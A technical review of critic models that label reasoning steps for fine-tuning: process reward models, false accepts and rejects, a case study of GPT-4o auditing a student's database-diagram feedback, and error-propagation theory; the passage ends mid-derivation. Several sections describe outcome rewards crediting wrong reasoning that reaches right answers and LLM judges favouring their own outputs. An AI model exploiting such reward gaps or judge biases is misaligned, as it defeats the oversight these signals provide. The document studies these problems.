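# Critic models that label reasoning steps for fine-tuning: rubrics, judging errors and their effect on the trained model

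## How a critic turns reasoning steps into training data, and what counts as a mistake

Large language models solve many problems more reliably when they write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers call these steps a reasoning trace, rationale or chain of thought. A critic is a separate model, usually a stronger one, that reads another model's trace and judges each step, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Developers then fine-tune the model that wrote the trace (the student) by continuing its training on text the critic has filtered, corrected or scored. Critics misjudge some steps, and the student then trains on those errors too.

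A model can reach the right final answer through a false step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from a DeepMind model whose reinforcement learning was based only on final answers. The problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model first multiplies three by two to get six masks a day. It then states that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies six by two to get 12, which is the correct answer.

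Outcome supervision bases the training signal on the final answer, so a trainer would compare 12 with the answer key and reward the whole trace, including the mistaken second step. Process supervision attaches a signal to each step, so it would reward the first multiplication but not the second step.

Uesato and colleagues picked that trace because it was especially bad, but solutions with a wrong step and a right answer are fairly common on hard problems. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had experts with doctoral-level mathematics check solutions from twelve open Qwen and Llama models. Among solutions with a right final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems (the GSM8K set), 18.8% on the competition set MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of olympiad problems. Those models are old now, but the rate probably still rises with difficulty,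 since newer models have the same trouble on harder problems.

One reason may be that models can sometimes produce the answer without reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had a small model answer competition problems with no reasoning and checked its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them 83% of the time on problems where the model's written solutions had jumped to the right result without a derivation, compared with 63% where the solutions were flawed in other ways but still reached the right result. They suspect memorisation. An outcome reward gives such a jump the same score as a proof.

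### From human labels to model labels

Uesato and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. Using GSM8K, they trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter model to imitate human-written solutions and another by reinforcement learning that rewarded only right final answers. When each version took a majority vote over 96 samples, their final answers were wrong about equally often (22.3% and 23.5%). Among the problems with right answers, the reasoning contained a mistake in 11.4% of cases for the version trained on human solutions and 19.8% for the version trained on final answers. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if two human raters had to agree on a mistake, and 31.7% if one were enough.

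They also asked people to mark the first major mistake in 1,560 model solutions and used these labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each reasoning step. The next year, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) released a much larger dataset, PRM800K, with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It has about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. When their PRM picked the best of many sampled solutions, the chosen answer was right for 78.2% of the test problems. They didn't change the model that wrote the solutions, so the result is about choosing among traces and isn't direct evidence about training a student. They also used their large PRM in place of people to label steps for smaller reward models, because human labels cost too much for the experiments they wanted.

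*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps without human annotators. From each step, a second model writes several continuations (eight in the main data), and a program checks their final answers. The "hard" estimate counts a step as good, with a score of 1, if any continuation reaches the right answer. The "soft" estimate is the fraction of continuations that do. If three of eight succeed, the step scores 1 under the hard estimate and 0.375 under the soft one.

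This takes few resources but measures something slightly different. The trace has already reached 12 by the end of Tyrion's second step, so nearly every continuation would give 12 and the step would pass. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a continuation corrects a wrong step and reaches the right answer, so the wrong step gets a good label.

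A critic that reads the step itself avoids this particular problem. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, labelled the same 860,000 solutions both ways, once with continuations and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as critic, and trained a PRM on each set. On *ProcessBench*, which asks for the first wrong step, the continuation-based PRM averaged 40.1 and the critic-based one 46.5. A PRM trained on 264,000 examples from PRM800K averaged 56.5, with less than a third of the data. So the critic beat the continuations and lost clearly to people. (When the same PRMs merely had to pick the best of eight answers, the order reversed, but by a point at most.)

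*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a process reward model (PRM) without expert labels. It inserts a plus or minus sign after each reasoning step and uses the probabilities an ordinary language model assigns to those signs to score every possible position of the first error. The PRM then trains on these scores.

### Five uses for a verdict

Once a critic has labeled the steps, the simplest way to handle a bad trace is to drop it. The remaining traces are used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in a chosen text, given the problem and the text so far. SFT trains the model to imitate every trace in the dataset, so it can't use a bad trace as an example of what to avoid. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to sample many traces from a strong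 model and keep those that reach the right answer through sound steps. This method doesn't use the critic's labels showing where the rejected traces went wrong.

In rewriting, the critic corrects the reasoning trace and keeps it. In *Audited Reasoning Refinement*, Bhattacharyya, Riazi and Rooshenas (2025) had GPT-4o delete invented claims from a weaker model's reasoning about database diagrams and add what the weaker model had missed. They then used the corrected text for supervised fine-tuning.

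A verdict can also produce a preference pair, two texts of which one is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs. Write π for the student's probability of a text and π₀ for the probability under a frozen copy from before training. DPO minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) ] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the gap. The loss falls as the chosen text becomes likelier relative to the rejected one. Nothing in the formula requires the chosen text to become likelier in absolute terms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues paired each repaired trace with the student's own output after SFT. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a model that searches documents before answering, pairs single steps according to the scores of a PRM.

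Reinforcement learning uses the critic's verdict as a reward for traces the student has just written. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the student writes several responses to one problem. Each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

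Suppose the group contains one sound solution to the mask problem, the faulty trace above, and two traces with wrong answers. The outcome rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, so both traces with right answers get an advantage of +1. If a critic instead scores every step 0 or 1 and the trace's reward is the product of those scores, one bad step reduces the reward to 0. The rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0, and the advantages are about +1.73 for the sound solution and −0.58 for the faulty trace. Marking one step wrong therefore makes training suppress the faulty trace instead of reinforcing it.

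Some schemes use finer-grained rewards. For critics that give graded scores, Xiao and Zhu describe rewarding each step by the change in score since the previous step. If the critic's confidence goes from 0.4 to 0.9 to 0.1, the second step gets +0.5 and the third gets −0.8. Their step-level version of GRPO standardises all step scores in the group, then adds them up from a given step to the end of the trace, so a later bad step still lowers the total for an early sound one. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a scheme that rewards a failed solution according to the fraction of its steps that come before the first mistake.

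The remaining use is to train a process reward model (PRM) on the critic's verdicts and use it for scoring. This takes far less compute than running a large critic on every trace during reinforcement learning, but it adds another learned model between the critic and the student, and that model makes its own errors. Ranking whole solutions also requires combining the PRM's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, while Wang and colleagues took the lowest.

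### Where a step ends, and where labelling stops

Before a critic can label steps, the text has to be split into them, and most pipelines do this at line breaks. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their model to put each step on a new line, and later work mostly splits at blank lines. But models use blank lines inconsistently. Zheng and colleagues found some solutions broken into fragments too short to hold a complete thought and others with several inferences in one paragraph. They removed all line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones. It also changed the content in under 0.5% of cases, and they removed solutions whose final answer had changed. Where the text is split affects the labels, because a long paragraph with one mistake is marked wrong as a whole, including the parts that are correct.

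Steps after the first error are harder to label. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a step that computes x = 2 where x should be 3. The algebra that follows may be flawless but use the wrong number. It isn't obvious whether those later steps count as correct, so most researchers label only up to the first error.

Papers differ in how they treat the steps after the first mistake. Uesato and colleagues counted every step from the first major mistake onward as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues had labellers stop at the first bad step, partly to save labour and partly to make process supervision easier to compare with outcome supervision. For a wrong solution, process supervision then adds only the location of the first mistake. Zhang and colleagues deleted the later steps from their training data. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) labels each prefix, meaning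 the problem plus all steps so far. A prefix that contains an error stays erroneous however it continues, so the labels can switch from good to bad only once.

Under this convention, if a fifteen-step trace goes wrong at step two, the labels give no information about the quality of the thirteen steps that follow. The convention also suits linear traces better than those reasoning models now write, in which the model often notices a mistake and goes back. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, labels every step. A later step counts as a propagated error if it relies on the earlier mistake as a premise, and as correct if it retracts the mistake or does not depend on it. This is more work for the labeller, who has to trace which steps depend on which.

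Researchers also differ over what counts as an error. Uesato and colleagues counted a step as an error if it contained incorrect information or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the solution. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) looks for the earliest step that commits to a false claim, whether or not that claim made the answer wrong. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains verifiers of mathematical proofs and marks the first step that lacks a justification, while *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification only when it makes the solution invalid. A true but unjustified step can therefore be an error in *LeanPRM* but not in *ProcessBench*. Over three checkpoints of one *LeanPRM* training run, the number of times the verifier flagged a step earlier than the one labeled in *ProcessBench* rose from 158 to 236 to 379. *LeanPRM* tentatively attributes this to the difference in convention but says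 the explanation has not been tested.

Experts disagree even when they apply the same rule. On the hardest problems in *ProcessBench*, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8% of the erroneous solutions kept in the benchmark, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions for lack of agreement.

### False accepts and false rejects

With a rule for errors in hand, a verdict on a step can come out in four ways.

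| | The step is sound | The step is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The critic passes it** | Right verdict | False accept |
| **The critic fails it** | False reject | Right verdict |

The same table works for whole answers. A critic that accepts "2 days in a day" makes a false accept. *LeanPRM* gives a good example of a false reject. It translates each step into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. One step uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the translation names the library theorem in a form that the installed version does not accept. The check fails, and the sound step gets the label "theorem misapplication".

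The false-accept rate is the share of wrong steps that the critic passes, and the false-reject rate is the share of sound steps that it fails. Many papers report the complements of these rates. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports the share of sound steps passed, the share of wrong steps caught, and their harmonic mean, the F1 score. *ProcessBench* does the same for whole solutions. The F1 score is low if either share is low, so a critic cannot score well by passing everything. But a lenient critic and a harsh one can have the same F1 score, and the difference between them matters for training.

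False accepts and false rejects do different damage depending on how developers use the critic's labels. If developers only drop rejected traces, a false reject loses a good example, while a false accept leaves a bad step in the student's training data. If the critic rewrites the steps it rejects, false rejects do more harm, because the critic replaces a correct step. When the labels are used for preference pairs or rewards, a false reject can push the student away from sound reasoning. A process reward model (PRM) trained on the labels can spread either mistake to traces the critic never saw, if it learns the pattern behind the mistake.

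The criteria themselves can also be wrong, which the table does not cover. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria and separates rubrics for the final output from rubrics for the intermediate steps. If a step rubric demands something it should not, a problem called rubric misspecification, even a critic that applies it perfectly produces bad labels.

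Vague criteria are a milder form of this problem. *PRO-Step* has its labelling model judge whether a reasoning step adds new and useful information. When a frontier model audited the labels, its agreement with them on these reasoning steps was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.82 on steps that give an answer. With agreement this low, it is hard to tell which model made the mistake.

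The reference labels may also be wrong. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined cases where a model rejected a proof that the dataset marked as correct. Many of the strongest models' rejections identified a real error that the annotators had missed, but smaller models wrongly rejected many proofs.

### The trouble with "false positive"

Most papers in this literature use "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but which mistake each term refers to depends on what the critic is looking for. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a positive verdict means the critic agrees with another model's answer. A false positive is therefore a false accept, where the critic endorses a wrong answer, and a false negative is a made-up objection to a right one. In *ACT as Human* (2025), the critic looks for errors in data labels, so a false positive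 is a false reject, where the critic flags a good label.

Other works use the phrase for something that is not a critic's verdict at all.

| Source | What "false positive" refers to | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* | A wrong step labelled as right | False accept of a step |
| *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* | A proof whose error the verifier missed | False accept of a whole proof |
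| Jia and colleagues | Positive means "contains an error", so it would be sound reasoning that the model flags | False reject of a prefix |
| Lightman and colleagues; Mang and colleagues | A solution with a right answer and wrong reasoning | A property of the trace |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | A claim the student invented | The student's own mistake |

A right answer reached by wrong reasoning is hard to judge. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) say that whether accepting one is a mistake depends on what the reward is for. A program that accepts Tyrion's 12 has made no mistake if the designer wants right answers, but it has produced a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning.

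## A case report: a guide model audits and rewrites a weaker model's reasoning

Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained a model to mark database homework. Their method, Reason-Refine-then-Align (September 2025), uses most of the parts introduced so far: a rubric, a stronger critic, rewriting, SFT and DPO. The trained model did well, but it is hard to tell how much the critic's corrections contributed.

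The homework consists of entity-relationship diagrams, which are plans for a database. A diagram shows the entities the database will hold, such as patients and health records, along with their attributes and the relationships between them. An entity is "weak" if it has no full key of its own. If a hospital numbers health records 1, 2, 3 separately for each patient, the records are weak, because "record 2" doesn't identify a record unless the patient is also known. A weak entity must have total participation in the relationship that identifies it, so no health record may exist without a patient. Designers draw total participation as a double line. In the diagram used as the running example, that line is single.

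The student model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. It takes the assignment's requirements and a structured text version of the diagram, then writes its reasoning, followed by feedback for the learner who drew the diagram. The critic is GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that Bhattacharyya and colleagues call the guide.

Since the student's own job is to find errors, mistakes can happen at two levels.

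| | Misses | Inventions |
|---|---|---|
| **Student, reading the diagram** | Overlooks the single line | Reports a fault the diagram doesn't have |
| **Guide, reading the student's trace** | Leaves an invented fault in the trace, or doesn't add the overlooked line | Deletes a sound remark, or adds a fault that isn't there |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues report scores only for the top row. These include scores for GPT-4o, which they also tested as a marker of diagrams, but they give no error rate for GPT-4o as a guide.

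### The audit

The guide works from a rubric for each database design. The rubric format comes from an earlier feedback system by two of the same authors, described in *LLM-Driven Feedback for Enhancing Conceptual Design Learning in Database Systems Courses* (Riazi and Rooshenas, 2024). For each requirement, a teacher writes a description, a list of criteria and some questions. The health-record requirement has seven criteria, including that the record must have total participation because it is a weak entity. In their example, a language model approved a diagram that treated the health record as an ordinary entity, but caught the mistake when it was given the criteria.

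On the diagram with the single line, the untrained student wrote that total participation was "correctly implied by its weak entity status". This gets the rule backwards, because a weak entity needs the double line and the learner still has to draw it. The trace shows the kind of error the audit would have to catch and correct, though the audit probably never processed it, since the diagram seems to belong to the hospital design that Bhattacharyya and colleagues kept for testing.

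GPT-4o lists the invented faults in the trace and the real errors it omits. The program then deletes the invented claims by string replacement and inserts a short explanation, also written by GPT-4o, for each omission. In the example, the insertion would explain that the health record lacks total participation, which it needs because it is a weak entity. It's less clear what happens to the student's mistaken approval of the participation, which isn't an invented fault. If it stayed, the trace would both approve and criticise the participation, but could still get a perfect score because GPT-4o's grading instructions count even a partial detection.

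The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of reported faults that are real) and recall (the share of real faults that are reported). Suppose the diagram has two faults, the single line and a missing key. The trace lists the missing key, omits the single line and includes a fault that the diagram doesn't have. Precision and recall are both 1/2, so F1 is 0.5. Deleting the false fault raises precision to 1 and F1 to 0.67. If the trace then also lists the single line, F1 rises to 1.

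After each round, the algorithm compares F1 with its value in the previous round, starting from 0. It stops once the change has been below 0.05 twice in a row, or after five rounds. Because this rule tests only whether the score has settled, the algorithm stops after round three both for a trace that GPT-4o repairs perfectly at the first attempt and for one stuck at an F1 of 0.5. No later step removes traces that settled at a low score. The appendix describes a stricter loop, which continues until precision and recall both reach 1 or five attempts run out. Even under that rule, a trace that fails all five attempts apparently stays in the data.

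In a second pass, for style, GPT-4o rewrites the audited trace to make it more coherent and readable. The algorithm keeps the new version only if its average style score rises and its F1 is no lower than the audited trace's. If a smoother version lost the sentence about the double line, F1 would fall from 1 to 0.67 and the algorithm would reject it. According to the main text, the pass then stops, but in the pseudo-code it discards the rejected version and tries again. The student's feedback goes through the factual audit but not the style pass.

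### Training on the audited text

The student trains first on reasoning, then on feedback. In the reasoning stage, it gets one epoch of SFT on the audited traces, then 50 steps of DPO with each audited trace preferred to the student's own post-SFT trace. The student then writes new reasoning for every training diagram. In the feedback stage, SFT and DPO train it to produce the audited feedback when given that reasoning.

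No critic checks the rejected traces, so if the student already catches the single line after SFT, DPO still treats its trace as the worse of the two. This has the same effect as a false reject, although no critic made a mistake. The pair is still useful if the audited version is better in other ways, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't report how often the rejected trace was wrong.

The feedback stage has a similar gap, because it pairs audited feedback with unaudited reasoning. When the feedback mentions the line but the fresh reasoning doesn't, the example trains the model to reach a conclusion that its reasoning doesn't support. That would work against the method's aim of making feedback depend on sound reasoning.

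### Results on planted errors

The 450 training diagrams come from three textbook designs: a company, a university and a small airport. GPT-4o made 150 faulty variants of each, 50 with one error, 50 with two and 50 with three. It planted errors of 11 types, such as wrong keys or missing participation. The test set is 150 variants of the hospital design, which the student never saw in training. Training and testing together therefore cover only four designs.

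| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, untrained | 66 | 54 | 59 |
| Student, SFT on feedback only | 41 | 43 | 42 |
| Student, SFT and DPO on feedback only | 64 | 65 | 65 |
| Full method without DPO on feedback | 77 | 71 | 74 |
| Full method | 79 | 74 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 74 | 74 | 74 |

The most surprising result is that SFT on feedback alone lowered the student's score to 42, 17 points below its score with no training. Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing reasoning stage, arguing that training only on outputs damages the reasoning that the outputs depend on. That may be right, though DPO on the same feedback then recovered 23 points without any training on reasoning.

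The most useful comparison is between the feedback-only student, which averaged 65, and the full method, which averaged 76, because the full method adds the reasoning stage. More than half of that gap comes from relationship types (whether a relationship identifies a weak entity), where the feedback-only student scored 15 and the full method 83. Reasoning should help with this error type, because the answer follows from whether either entity is weak. Without this error type, though, the averages would be about 70 and 75, so the 11-point gain is less solid than it looks.

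The trained student's two-point lead over GPT-4o is too small to mean much. The test set contains about 300 planted errors, so a recall of 74% is uncertain by roughly five points either way from chance alone, and all the errors are in variants of one diagram. Recall is the same for both models, so any advantage the trained student has comes from reporting fewer nonexistent errors. A 7-billion-parameter student also improved, from 46 to 55, but stayed far below GPT-4o.

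### GPT-4o as grader, and the expert review

GPT-4o also graded the test. The grading prompt contained the planted errors, the correct diagram and two pieces of feedback labelled "LLM" and "deepseek", so the grading wasn't blind.

Two known biases could affect such a grader in opposite directions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass an output that objectively failed a criterion if the output was their own. They didn't test GPT-4o, but the same bias here would raise the GPT-4o baseline's score and make the student's lead look smaller than it is.

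The other bias would favour the trained students. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained small models on text from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3 and then had the same three models judge the results. In four of six comparisons, the judges clearly favoured students trained on their own text. The researchers measured how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. Between GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral-7B as the student, the excess was 23.6% after SFT and 5.2% after DPO. It was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and finding planted errors from a list is closer to those than to judging an essay. The bias can't have been overwhelming in this case, since the student with SFT on feedback alone had also learned from GPT-4o's corrections and came last.

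Bhattacharyya and colleagues avoided both problems by having experts review 60 samples of feedback on real homework, with no planted errors. Only three error types were common enough to score. (Cardinality is how many items on one side of a relationship may link to how many on the other.)

| Error type | Full method: precision / recall / F1 | GPT-4o: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinality | 89 / 80 / 84 | 67 / 54 / 60 |
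| Keys | 83 / 50 / 62 | 60 / 43 / 50 |
| Total participation | 69 / 47 / 56 | 50 / 11 / 18 |

This is the best evidence for the method. The trained student beat its guide on all three types, by a much wider margin than on the planted errors, and GPT-4o had no part in the grading. But the sample is small, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't give the number of mistakes behind each percentage or say whether the experts knew which model had written what. The trained student still failed to flag about half of the missing double lines. F1 also doesn't measure whether feedback is fit to send. For example, one sample from the trained student ends with a note that the feedback should be clear and concise, which looks like part of its reasoning left in by mistake.

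### The guide had the answer key

In the expert review, GPT-4o found 11% of the missing total participations, while the student it had guided found 47%. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o didn't have to find the errors when it acted as guide.

GPT-4o had inserted the errors into the training diagrams, so each diagram had a list of its errors. According to the appendix, the audit uses the same prompt as the grading, which includes that list and the correct diagram, so the guide only has to decide whether the trace mentions each error. The main text is consistent with this, since it describes F1 as coverage of the true errors. But according to a comment in the pseudo-code, F1 is computed against the rubric, which would mean that the guide had to find the errors itself. The appendix is probably the most reliable source, because it gives the most detail and includes the prompt.

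If so, the experiment tests a critic with an answer key, and the training data were probably much cleaner than an unaided critic would produce. On real, unmarked homework, GPT-4o would have no such list and would have to detect the errors from the rubric. When it did this as a baseline, it missed 26% of the planted errors on average.

It might do much worse on the running example. When Riazi and Rooshenas had experts check 100 pieces of feedback from their earlier system, which also had rubrics, every total participation fault the system reported was real, but it caught only 20% of those present. They explain that the assignment had only one such constraint, attached to a weak entity, and the model usually commented on the weak entity instead. An audit that missed the fault in this way would leave the student's reassurance about the double line in place, and SFT would then train the student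 to repeat it.

Detection also seems to depend on what other errors are present. In one demonstration, Bhattacharyya and colleagues removed a total participation constraint from a diagram of patients and medical tests, then added other errors one at a time. GPT-4o reported the missing constraint when the diagram had one or two errors, but said the participation was correct when there were three. The trained student reported the missing constraint every time. This is a single hand-picked sequence, but GPT-4o had the relevant criterion in its prompt throughout.

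GPT-4o has since made false rejects on the same point in a real course. *An Educator-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent for Scaffolded Feedback in Conceptual Database Design* (Riazi and Rooshenas, 2026) describes a classroom system from summer 2026 in which GPT-4o, not the trained student, diagnosed the diagrams. One diagnosis wrongly took total participation as a sign that the relationship should be an identifying one, and the learner made that change. In other cases, the learner followed a wrong claim in the feedback. Riazi and Rooshenas picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't report how often such errors occur. If such a diagnosis served as an audit, it would insert a false fault into the trace.

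Even with a key, GPT-4o can misjudge whether a vague sentence counts as mentioning a fault. And if it accidentally planted an error that isn't in the key, the audit would delete a correct report of that error as an invention. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe no human check of the generated diagrams.

### What the audit adds

The full method beat training on feedback alone, but the gain could have come from training the student on reasoning, from the audit's corrections to that reasoning, or from both. Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not train a student on its own uncorrected reasoning, which would have helped separate the two effects.

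In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on a different task, answering questions from several supplied documents. Their student model, Qwen3-8B, wrote its own reasoning traces. A stronger model revised the traces that had reached the right answer and repaired the failed ones with access to the correct answer. The researchers then kept the versions that best helped a frozen copy of the student recover the right answer.

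| Training | Exact answers, same benchmark (%) | Exact answers, another benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 |
| Student's own correct traces, unedited | 42.6 | 52.1 |
| Three methods that select traces | 53.9 to 56.8 | 60.0 to 63.0 |
| Revised and repaired traces | 58.4 | 68.6 |

Training on the edited traces beat training on the unedited ones by about 16 points on both benchmarks. The editing can't be credited with all of that gain, because the full recipe also selects traces and puts extra weight on the final answer. Methods that only selected traces achieved most of the gain on the first benchmark and between about half and two-thirds of it on the second. If the same holds for database diagrams, part of the 11-point gain in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' experiment would have come without the audit. The tasks have too little in common to estimate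 how large that part is.

Corrections written by a model that knows the answer may also skip the reasoning that leads to it. In *HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model repairs its failed solutions using hints drawn from the known answer. Models given such hints tend to jump to the answer, sometimes openly citing it as the reason. To filter out these shortcuts, *HEAL* looks for steps that are themselves surprising and after which the answer suddenly becomes nearly certain, and it drops the worst-scoring fifth of the traces. Bhattacharyya and colleagues have no such filter. A sentence inserted from a list of known errors can correctly state that the double line is missing without showing how a reader would notice it.

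A student can also learn to predict corrections without learning to make them. In a pilot in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), a teacher with access to the solution wrote corrections that continued from a student's error, and a verifier kept the correct ones. SFT on these made two small Qwen3 models better at predicting corrections on new questions. But when the models continued from an error themselves, they reached the right answer less often than models given only the standard training, in which the teacher's guidance covers the student's whole output. The pilot used only 125 and 102 questions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' student improved on a new design and on real homework, so it must have learned more than imitation, but the pilot shows that a correct audit doesn't guarantee a better student.

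### Keep, repair or drop at Pinterest

*PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a simpler way to use a critic's verdict. Pinterest screens posts for low quality with a small model that reads images and text, and that scores only the posts left undecided by filters that need less compute. The system then passes each post or sends it to a human reviewer. For the small model's training, a teacher model writes a rationale for each human decision, and a separate review agent judges whether the rationale is faithful, given the post and the decision.

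In its verdicts, the agent identifies the kind of fault, such as confabulation, attention to an irrelevant feature, or "forced rationalization". The last is a risk for any teacher that must justify a label it was given. Depending on the verdict, the pipeline keeps the rationale, sends it back to the teacher with comments for repair, or drops it from training. Unlike GPT-4o in the database study, the agent judges whole rationales and doesn't edit the text. It also can't change the human label.

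In a sampled check, 92.2% of the rationales were judged faithful. Of the 7.8% flagged, 44.4% seemed to come from mistakes in the human labels, which made them candidates for removal, and 38.8% were teacher errors that a new attempt could fix. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, by contrast, assume in their audit that the reference labels are correct.

The screening model runs in production, but the evidence on the review agent comes only from this offline sample. Gao and colleagues don't report how often the agent passes a bad rationale or flags a good one. They found that training with rationales raised the share of posts the small model could pass without human review from 42.9% to 46.9%, while it missed slightly fewer bad posts. They didn't compare training on reviewed rationales with training on unreviewed ones, so the effect of the filtering on the trained model is unknown here too.

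## Theory: from the critic's error rates to errors in the training signal

If a critic makes random mistakes at known rates, we can easily calculate how many of them reach the student. The calculation differs between filtering, where the critic's judgments determine which traces to keep, and reinforcement learning, where they become rewards.

### Filtering steps and whole traces

Let e be the share of the student's steps that are wrong, a the critic's false-accept rate and b its false-reject rate. A step is sound and passes with probability (1 − e)(1 − b). It is wrong and passes with probability e·a. Bayes' rule then gives the purity of the filtered data, which is the share of passed steps that are sound:

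purity = (1 − e)(1 − b) / [(1 − e)(1 − b) + e·a].

Suppose 5% of steps are wrong, and the critic passes 20% of wrong steps and fails 5% of sound ones. Purity, the share of passed steps that are sound, is 0.9025/0.9125, or 98.9%, so the filter cuts the share of wrong steps from 5% to 1.1%.

Developers usually keep or drop whole traces, though. Suppose a trace has ten steps and the filter keeps it only if every step passes. If mistakes are independent from step to step, each figure for a trace is the corresponding figure for a step raised to the tenth power. The table compares these traces with traces from harder problems, where 20% of steps are wrong, using the same critic for both.

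| Out of 1,000 ten-step traces | 5% of steps wrong | 20% of steps wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct before filtering | 599 | 107 |
| Kept by the filter | 400 | 107 |
| Kept and fully correct | 358 | 64 |
| Share of kept traces that are fully correct | 90% | 60% |
| Share of fully correct traces thrown away | 40% | 40% |

Even a critic that wrongly fails only 5% of sound steps will reject 40% of flawless ten-step traces, because a trace is kept only if every step passes. With thirty-step traces, in which each step has a 5% chance of being wrong, the same critic rejects 79% of the flawless traces, and only 72% of the traces it keeps are flawless.

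In the 5% column, halving false accepts would raise the share of kept traces that are flawless from 90% to 95%, but the critic would still discard 40% of all flawless traces. Halving false rejects would cut that loss to 22% and leave the share at 90%.

The same critic also gives worse data on harder problems, even if its error rates don't change. Passing the critic multiplies the odds that a step is sound by (1 − b)/a, which is 4.75 here. On the easier problems, odds of 19 to 1 become about 90 to 1. On the harder ones, odds of 4 to 1 become 19 to 1, so the filtered steps are only as clean as the easier problems' steps were before filtering. The filter also shifts the dataset toward easier problems. If half of the original traces come from the harder problems, only about a fifth of the kept traces do.

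### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-N selection, the student writes N answers to a problem and the critic picks one. Developers mostly use this at inference time, but the picked answers can also become training data.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue that the critic's two kinds of mistake do unequal harm here. Their theorem covers a critic that accepts or rejects each answer, with the final pick coming at random from the accepted ones. If an answer is right with probability p, the critic accepts a share q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a of all answers. For large N, the chance of picking a right answer is about

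[1 − (1 − q)ᴺ] × p(1 − b)/q.

The bracketed term is the probability that the critic accepts at least one of the N answers, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and sampling more answers doesn't change it.

Suppose the student is right 30% of the time. If the critic accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects no right ones, success levels off at 68% however many answers the student writes. If it accepts no wrong answers but rejects half of the right ones, success is 80% with ten answers and 96% with twenty, and approaches 100% as the student writes more. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false accepts limit the achievable success rate, while false rejects only increase the number of answers needed.

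That conclusion needs a qualification, because the theorem considers each type of error without the other. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives an exact formula with the same ceiling, p(1 − b)/q, which depends on the false-reject rate b whenever there are any false accepts. In the example with 20% false accepts, adding 50% false rejects lowers the ceiling from 68% to 52%. Doubling false accepts to 40% instead would lower it by the same amount, since either change halves (1 − b)/a.

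The asymmetry is still large for a fairly accurate critic. Raising the false accept rate from 5% to 10% halves the ratio, while the same rise in the false reject rate lowers it by about 5%.

Many systems pick the highest-scoring answer instead of choosing at random among accepted ones. Iyengar shows that the ceiling then depends on the proportion of correct answers among those with the highest scores. This proportion can be higher or lower than the critic's average, so a critic that is usually reliable can still do badly if it gives a few wrong answers its highest scores.

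### Why the group average removes a constant

Reinforcement learning also uses the responses the critic rejects, so purity no longer describes the training signal. Let the true reward r be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. A noisy critic gives a wrong response a reward of 1 with probability a, and a right response a reward of 1 with probability 1 − b. One formula covers both:

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b)·r = a + J·r.

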